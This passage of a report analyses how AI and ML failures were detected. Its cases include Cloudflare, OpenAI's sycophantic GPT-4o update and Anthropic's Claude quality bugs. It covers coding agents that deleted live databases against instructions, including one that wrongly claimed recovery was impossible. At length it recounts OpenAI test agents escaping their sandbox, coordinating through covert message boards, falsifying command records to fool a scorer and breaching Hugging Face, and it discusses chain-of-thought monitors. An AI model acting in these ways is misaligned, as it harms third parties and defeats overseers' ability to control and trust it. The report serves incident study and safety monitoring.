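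It is uncertain when Zillow noticed the failure. The company confirmed on 18 October that it had paused new purchases, but blamed a backlog of renovations. Jaeger alleges that executives had privately expressed doubts about the company's price forecasts throughout the year. If so, Zillow took many months to respond.

Even with the pause, Zillow expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought when the quarter began. It had presumably bought some of these before the pause and had already signed contracts for others. These later losses make up almost half of the total, so pausing a few weeks earlier could have saved a large sum.

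### Cloudflare's bot scores

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers web pages and blocks attacks for many websites. On 18 November 2025 a fault in the data for one of its machine learning models caused its worst outage since 2019. The model gives each web request a bot score, which website owners can use to block automated visitors. It reads a "feature file" that lists the traits it uses to predict the score. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network.

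According to Cloudflare's postmortem (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the feature file did not specify which part of the database to read, so it now also returned duplicate entries from a second part. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software crashed and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

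An automated test detected the failure at 11:31, and an engineer began investigating a minute later. The postmortem's timeline puts the first errors at 11:28, three minutes before detection, but its introduction puts them at 11:20, which would make the delay 11 minutes. Cloudflare fixed the main problem at 14:30 and the remaining services by 17:06.

Engineers spent most of the response finding the cause. They first investigated a storage service whose slow responses were only a symptom, and they suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. Engineers were not confident that the feature file had caused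 the outage until 13:37, 126 minutes after the alert. They needed another 53 minutes to restore a good version.

At 13:05, before they knew the cause, they switched two affected services to an older version of the traffic-handling software, where the fault did less damage.

That older version did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers still using it saw no error pages, but those who had set rules to block bots would have turned away many human visitors. A monitor that counted only error pages would have missed this failure, even while detecting the errors that the same file caused for other customers.

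A program that counted the features in each file before sending it out could have caught both. A holiday or a busy day should not triple the count, and the software's limit was already known. Although the database update was staged, each bad file still went to the whole network, so the update lacked the protection of a canary release, which sends a change to a small share of traffic first. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, and to add switches that turn off a feature everywhere at once.

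### How engineers trace a problem to its cause

Cloudflare's engineers knew that something had broken, but the engineer in Underwood's fictional yarn shop, Gabi, has only reports from customer support and finance. Gabi does not yet know whether the reports have the same cause or whether the model is involved.

Gabi first talks to the engineers who build and run the model and to the retail managers. The model's settings have not changed, it has trained on new data, and the live features match the training features. That makes a broken model, a serving fault or a stale model unlikely.

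Next, Gabi and a colleague, Imani, compare 100,000 customer searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. They find that the searches have changed with the warm weather, and that the model is recommending odd substitutes for light yarn that is out of stock. If people had been searching for the same things and getting different results, Gabi and Imani would again have suspected the model.

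Retraining the model would not have put the yarn back in stock. A monitor on the share of searches whose best match was out of stock might have pointed to the cause days earlier, but machine learning engineers may not think to build one. Underwood observes that machine learning outages often involve more parts of an organisation than other outages do. Investigating them can also expose customers' private searches, so Underwood recommends controlling staff access to the searches and logging what staff view.

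Underwood's claim that many such incidents are "detected first in public" is an experienced engineer's judgement, and the talk gives no measured rate. The cases in this section cannot be used to estimate one, because they became known through press coverage, investor disclosures or a postmortem. In two of the five, the first known warning came from users or customers. In another two, the public record does not show who noticed first.

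| Case | Onset | First noticed by | End of the harm | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | Probably about February 2022 | Unknown | Unity forecast a near-full recovery by the fourth quarter of 2022 | About $110 million in expected lost revenue |
| Meta's advertising | 1 a.m. Pacific time, 23 April 2023 | Advertisers, in public; any earlier internal alert is unknown | Same day | Undisclosed; Meta refunded some advertisers |
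| Instagram Reels | No later than 25 or 26 February 2025 | Users, in public; any earlier internal alert is unknown | 26 or 27 February 2025 | Number of people affected undisclosed |
| Zillow | Unclear, during 2021 | Unknown | Purchases paused by 18 October 2021, but losses continued | $544 million to $569 million, including expected losses |
| Cloudflare | 11:20 or 11:28 UTC, 18 November 2025 | An automated test | 14:30 for most traffic, 17:06 for all services | No figure in the postmortem |

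## Language-model services whose answers got worse

Most of a chatbot's answers are never followed by an outcome that shows whether they were good, whereas Zillow eventually learned what each house was worth by selling it. A fluent reply can be worse than last month's without causing a server error. Developers therefore test new versions before release with evaluations, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. After release, they depend heavily on users' ratings and complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic have described several cases in which the evaluation results looked fine but users then found the service worse.

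### OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

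The problem arose during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

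Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to different versions, the few who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked with the model said that it "felt" slightly off. The testers were more worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

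OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision. The test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and usage patterns. Training had already rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, so a model that had learned to flatter would also do well in the test. The unease of OpenAI's testers was the only warning that didn't depend on users' approval. However, OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot tell how many good updates it would have blocked by always acting on those doubts.

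The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. BusinessGhana's *Why ChatGPT became too sycophantic* recounts that users posted screenshots over the weekend of ChatGPT praising dangerous decisions, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on Sunday. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

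OpenAI gives no clock times, but these dates mean the rollback began between 72 and 120 hours after the first users received the update. The detection delay was about three days at most, and the response delay was about two. OpenAI was watching usage and feedback throughout the weekend, but its account does not show whether an internal signal or the public mockery came first.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected users to notice little difference. It also planned an "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before a release.

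### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

The flattery reached ChatGPT's users within two days, and they could all recognise it from a screenshot. Users of Anthropic's Claude had a more confusing experience in August 2025, when three unrelated faults affected different models at overlapping times. The table combines dates from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and its status-page record of the same events, *Model output quality* (2025).

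| Fault | Effect | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Servers set up for much longer conversations handled ordinary requests, and the answers got worse | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September |
| Wrong setting on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
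| Compiler bug | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, 25 or 26 August to 4 or 5 September; Opus 3 until 12 September; probably some Sonnet 4 requests |

The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests over servers, which unexpectedly misrouted far more of them. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user whose first message went to a wrong server would probably have the next ones go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%, so a customer there could have noticed nothing wrong while another customer using the same model elsewhere repeatedly got worse answers.

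Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a passage that gives part of the reason: "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". If an evaluation scores only whether Claude finishes a task, a mistake that Claude later corrects does not lower the score, although a user would have seen it. Anthropic also did not run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, and a test sent to a correctly configured server cannot detect that customers' requests are going to a different one. Engineers tried changes on small "canary" groups first, but this can only reveal problems that somebody is measuring.

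The compiler bug was hard to reproduce even for engineers looking for it. To choose each word, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and discards the unlikely ones. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the most probable candidate could differ between steps and was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround for dropped words in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Whether this bug appeared depended on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

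The complaints Anthropic received were hard to interpret. Willison observed that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, so a company has some reason to discount them. Anthropic's users also had other problems to complain about. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Underwood, who told the yarn-shop story and had since become Anthropic's head of reliability, on capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change, because Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints to recent infrastructure changes. Its privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback.

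If the jump in complaints counts as notice, the routing fault had a detection delay of 24 days and a response delay of six days. The date of notice is uncertain because earlier complaints may already have worried someone at the company. Anthropic opened a public incident only in the first week of September.

By then Anthropic had already announced a partial fix. In a notice that Willison quoted on 30 August, it said that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, until the company rolled back a change on 28 August. The dates match those of the wrong server setting, which kept corrupting Sonnet 4's answers for another five days. Having just found one cause of some of the complaints, engineers may have been slower to suspect a second and a third, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

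The company's remedies were more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on the live service, a pre-release test for unexpected characters, and better tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations. InfoQ also quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check whether a single function returns the right result. The criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because a test can check whether code picks the most probable word from a list. A unit test could still have missed the bug, which appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). Nor would it have checked whether requests reached the right servers.

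### Claude Code's decline in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem, about three more overlapping problems. They affected Claude Code (a program in which Claude reads, writes and runs software for a user) and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to a lower default for how long Claude reasons, a caching bug, and an instruction to write less.

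On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and a message in the program explained the change. The lower default lasted 34 days, until 7 April. It does not count as an incident here because it was a deliberate trade-off, like the hypothetical bank's strict threshold. Anthropic later called it the wrong trade-off. It had made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Users' complaints about the lower default were justified, but they made it harder to spot complaints about the caching bug that began three weeks after the change.

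That bug lasted 15 days, from 26 March to 10 April. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available. It also stores recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next message cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached text is gone, so the next message requires processing the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who explained that reprocessing a very long conversation could use up a large part of a customer's allowance.

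Anthropic's engineers meant to save returning users money by deleting Claude's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but a bug made the program delete it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

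The code had passed several human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. But the bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. An internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and so did an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

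The instruction to write less was in place from 16 to 20 April. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so the company told Claude to use at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance, and Anthropic does not report how much its scores normally vary, but chance is less likely because both models showed the same drop.

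Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, long before it understood them. Two of the three changes overlapped for 12 days, and then none was active from 10 to 16 April. In the feedback as a whole, Claude seemed to get worse, recover and get worse again, with different symptoms each time. Anthropic found this hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

An outsider, Stella Laurenzo, found a clearer signal by counting actions instead of complaints. InfoQ reports that Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (requests by Claude to read a file, run a program and so on). The audit found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. Laurenzo could see this without knowing whether any edit was correct. A monitor on how often Claude read a file before changing it might have revealed the same shift,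 although Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims.

Anthropic also tested whether an AI reviewer could have caught the caching bug. It gave its automated review tool the faulty code changes and the other code needed to understand them. The tool found the bug when using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test covered one bug that engineers already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the tool raised. Opus 4.7 also wasn't released until 16 April, six days after the fix.

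Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt. It also plans to release changes that could make Claude less capable gradually, after a longer trial period. Part of this plan repeats its September 2025 promise of better evaluations. The earlier remedies were for the servers that run the model, and this time Anthropic could confirm immediately that those were working properly. The new faults were in the program built around the model, where the company's evaluations were narrower.

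### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent and Claude Code's main competitor, had gone through a similar episode the previous autumn. Users complained that it had got worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed any immediate sign of decline. OpenAI nevertheless assigned several of its best engineers to investigate full-time for a week.

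The engineers found no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so they removed it. A bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They also found that Codex became less accurate each time it summarized a long conversation to make room for more, and that a growing share of sessions were long enough to need this. Users with these long sessions would get worse results even if the model hadn't changed.

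Two of the OpenAI engineers' methods address the weaknesses that slowed Anthropic. All of the company's staff switched to the same setup as outside users, and a new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer. A cluster of complaints can then point to a faulty group of servers even if users describe their problems in completely different ways.

OpenAI published its findings on 31 October 2025, but its investigation had missed another fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside user, johnzfitch, traced this fault to a security change in a version released on 1 October. johnzfitch reported the cause and a way to reproduce it on 8 January 2026, after the fault had been in public use for 99 days. This is johnzfitch's own account, but it links to a fix in OpenAI's code.

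### Goblins in ChatGPT

Six days after Anthropic explained Claude Code's problems, OpenAI published a postmortem about a much less harmful one. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in a check of the model's verbal habits. Its use had risen by 175%, but nobody found this alarming at the time.

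The habit grew with later models, and after the launch of GPT-5.4 a second analysis found it concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. The reward signal for that personality had tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. Training then spread the habit to answers without the Nerdy setting, partly because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training examples.

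OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, about four months after it first measured the rise. GPT-5.5 had started training before engineers found the cause, and it also mentioned goblins often, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex. A mistake in the reward signal can thus affect versions after the one in which someone discovers it. The GPT-4o rollback had been simpler because OpenAI could return to an earlier model that flattered users less.

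No evaluation score fell in this case, because an answer that mentions a goblin can still be correct. The evaluations did not measure what had changed, and neither did the tests that GPT-4o and the shorter Claude Code answers had passed. A company can add a test for sycophancy or goblins once it knows about them, but the next problem may be a habit that nobody has thought to measure.

### Who publishes, and who looks bad

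Users or ordinary staff gave the useful early warnings in most of these cases. The cases show that users can notice problems that extensive testing misses. They don't show how often this happens, because companies mostly publish postmortems about failures that customers have already noticed.

All of these postmortems come from two companies, and such accounts are unusual even for them. In the 2025 postmortem, as Willison quotes it, Anthropic said that it did not "typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure". OpenAI gave less detail when it opened an incident entitled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October 2026. Its notice listed three affected services and said that the company was investigating "a potential issue", so a customer could not tell whether answers were slow, missing or wrong.

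Disclosing faults can hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic has described six separate changes that made Claude worse, with dates, and a buyer who counted admitted faults would rank it below a competitor that had published nothing. The competitor may have had fewer faults, found fewer, or kept quiet about them. Some readers also used the details against Anthropic. InfoQ reports that one commenter suspected the company of deleting Claude's old reasoning to save money and using waiting times as an excuse.

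Publishing late also draws criticism. Some Claude Code users told Fortune that they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's early response, which had implied that nothing was wrong. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during a problem, because many otherwise assume that the fault is theirs. On 10 March 2026, Anthropic didn't yet know what was wrong, but it could have told customers that it was investigating. They might then have sent more of the specific, reproducible examples that Anthropic later credited with helping it find the faults.

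## AI agents that took harmful actions

An AI agent can run commands and change data itself, so it can do serious damage before anyone has read what it wrote. A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. It also said that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

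In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, linked Amazon's coding tool Kiro to a 13-hour interruption of an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon disputed the account. It blamed user error, because an engineer had broader access permissions than intended, and called the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence. It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region in mainland China. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it did so.

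Both deletions probably took seconds or minutes, so even a perfect monitor could only have let recovery start sooner. Separate databases, or a second person's approval before a change to a live system, can prevent such damage. Detection matters more when agents do harm over several days, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

### OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it ran this internal test without production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents left their isolated test environment and entered other companies' systems by combining leaked credentials with software flaws, some previously unknown.

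The event counts as an incident here because the agents harmed outside organisations in a way OpenAI did not intend, even though they were not serving customers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the event in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

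The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other messages in an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed in these messages were among the 198 unsolved ones.

### Warnings before the breach

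On 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first message, a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. It doesn't describe how the team responded.

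On 27 June a security monitor alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning of its internal research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator control of the package service on 26 June, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

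The agents overloaded the service, which went down late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, took the service offline and rebuilt it. Rebuilding it also wiped the message board. They removed a shared password, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control, and reported the flaw to the service's developer. Some of OpenAI's responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but according to the company, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about it or understand why communication between agents mattered.

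OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again by another route just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. The repair had closed the earlier route without changing what the agents were trying to do. Knight Capital's repair after its 2011 trading error had been just as narrow.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The 27 June alert is the clearest case of failing to act, because the monitor worked and people investigated and correctly identified the evaluation responsible.

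### The breach and two separate investigations

On 9 July, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform. The platform itself was not compromised. The breach of Hugging Face began at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when an agent obtained confidential settings from one of its servers. The agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server that afternoon. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

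METR estimated that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, so it took less than three days to detect the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits an AI-assisted monitor with finding the intrusion. A language model separated security alerts from routine noise, and several related signals revealed the attack. When the disclosure was published, Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack. The company also improved its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week". Because the intrusion had spread over a weekend, this change suggests that an alert may have waited until someone returned to work, though Hugging Face doesn't confirm this.

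Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, which briefly slowed its response. It switched to an open-weight model on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own monitor raised the decisive alert, about unusual account activity in its research systems, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Nothing in the alert linked the activity to Hugging Face.

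Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. These agents could do a lot of new damage in an afternoon, whereas a response in under six hours would have been good for most of the language-model failures in the previous section.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had also seen the address of OpenAI's package service while investigating. Each company held part of the evidence, and they connected it four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

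In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems by the time the two teams made contact. The activity OpenAI discovered took place on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

### Which delay to count

The detection delay ranges from 68 days to less than nothing, depending on which events count as onset and notice.

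| Possible onset | Delay if notice was the 27 June alert | Delay if notice was the 19 July alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May: first message between agents | 46 days | 68 days |
| 26 May: agents first write files to an outside platform | 32 days | 54 days |
| 9 July: break-in at Modal's customer | None; notice came 12 days earlier | 10 days |
| 11 July: breach of Hugging Face | None; notice came 14 days earlier | 8 days |

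Dating detection of the July breach to the alert of 27 June is the most favourable choice for OpenAI's detection but the least favourable for its response. People who could have recommended stopping the evaluation knew about the message board two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. On this reading, the response delay lasted 22 days, until responders began shutting the evaluation down on 19 July. This reading is better because a dismissed alert still counts as notice.

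Recording these events as two incidents would hide that OpenAI restarted the activity two days after taking the package service offline on 5 July. Both involved the same evaluation and the same service, and OpenAI reports that it had trained the research model behind the July attack while the earlier message board existed. An analyst could still reasonably separate them, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs using a new route. The first incident would then have a detection delay of 46 days and a response delay of eight days, and the second would begin in July.

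Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert on 19 July. OpenAI's detection therefore did not shorten that attack, although it limited the damage to OpenAI's own network. From OpenAI's side, the breach escaped monitoring, because another organisation noticed it first.

### Earlier activity that OpenAI found later

As OpenAI investigated, it extended the record to earlier dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August, and its timeline begins with a training run on 7 May. The technical report of 26 August goes back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the package service. Counting from April would give a delay of 90 days, but nobody has linked that file to any harm or to communication between agents, so it is better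 treated as part of the dormant period.

On 26 May, agents used Hugging Face users' exposed access tokens to create a repository on the platform and set up a small web application there. An agent had already used one of these tokens on 13 May to look for a file. The 26 May activity came from a different research workload than the July breach, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two. But using other people's accounts without permission affects third parties, even if it causes no known damage. On that view, the onset was in May, although the serious harm came in July.

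It is unclear how many people at OpenAI knew about such behaviour at the time. Several of its researchers told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, but METR doesn't report when the researchers learned this. If they knew in May, there were more warnings than the two OpenAI describes, but they may have learned it only from the investigation.

OpenAI also revised its description of the problem in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updated from July to September. The company says it first understood the event mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to harmful strategies to solve hard tasks. Its initial view helps explain the repair of 5 July. A security engineer would see a flaw in a package service as something to patch, while someone studying the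 models' behaviour might have asked what the agents would try next.

### Would OpenAI's current monitoring have caught it?

These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI already used other AI models to monitor this reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

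The claim is plausible because the agents' reasoning was unusually open. One wrote "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and another called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to join. METR found that agents falsified the records of some of their commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, trying to fool the evaluation's automatic scorer, but they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning.

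The number of agents would also have made the problem easier to detect. More than 50 had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. If a monitor had recognised the problem in only 5% of the runs it read, independently for each run, the probability of missing it in all 50 would have been 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. That probability would have been higher if the monitor kept making the same mistake, but a monitor would not have needed to be very accurate to raise one alert.

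The test may overstate how well the monitor would have worked in July. OpenAI acknowledges that it tuned a monitor for its retrospective review to find more of the behaviour seen in the incident, but it doesn't state whether it tuned the deployed system the same way. If it did, the system was tested on behaviour it had already been tuned to find. A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings and run it on other failures that nobody had used to improve it.

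OpenAI also didn't publish a false-alarm rate. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 runs in a week, it would page staff about every 50 minutes, and they might soon start dismissing alerts. At 0.01%, it would produce two false pages in the week, which staff could easily check. The rate matters even more because OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a page.

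No outside group has replicated the result. METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and METR did not see the technical report before publication. METR did run a small related test when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts for falsified commands. The search missed several real cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because falsified commands are harder to find than open discussion of an attack, but it shows that an AI reader can overlook important behaviour in these records.

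Even if OpenAI's claim is correct, an earlier page might not have prevented all the harm. A page "more than a day" before the first disclosure of Hugging Face's settings would have come no later than 04:38 on 10 July. Agents had broken into the application on Modal 20 hours before that time. OpenAI doesn't give the exact time of the hypothetical page, so it could have come before or after the break-in.

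To help, the page would also have needed a better response than the alert of 27 June, when the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. A day's warning would have been enough to protect Hugging Face if responders had acted as quickly as they did on 19 July, when they took about five and a half hours to start stopping the runs.

The claim also covers only the period from July onward. The agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and OpenAI doesn't report whether its monitors covered those training runs. If they did, nobody stopped the behaviour for weeks despite the monitoring. If they didn't, testing the current system on the May records would show whether it could have caught the problem before it spread.

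A much simpler monitor might also have worked. On 20 July, OpenAI copied the part of the package service that held the main message board. That part contained about 20 million files and folders, although the service had been rebuilt only two weeks before. METR's initial inspection suggested that ordinary use accounted for less than 5% of the entries that weren't messages. Comparing the number of new entries per hour with normal package downloads would probably have revealed something strange, without anyone having to interpret an agent's reasoning. The comparison would not have explained the cause, but responders had reason to watch the rebuilt service because it had already crashed once from the same kind of overuse.

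OpenAI also reports tests of the safeguards it had switched off. In an experiment after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they had the instructions and surrounding software of a customer product. In preliminary tests, a second AI model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results suggest that the same breach was much less likely in ordinary use, but it was still possible because agents shared what they found. Reducing 700 attackers a hundredfold would leave seven, and a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials that the rest could then use.

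### Limits of METR's investigation

METR investigated an incident at OpenAI with access that outside investigators rarely get. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read agents' unredacted reasoning, questioned nine researchers and asked for more data when the first set proved incomplete.

OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later set of 1,196 covered nearly all the agents that had used the main message board. METR revised its report substantially after each return visit. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back, the report would have relied on transcripts chosen for their connection with the attack, which could have made participation look more common than it was.

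OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the messages in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The investigation also didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. METR could establish a great deal about what the agents did, but it did not examine why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

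The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research model that drove the attack. They had to ask for data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that wanting other companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about editing and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

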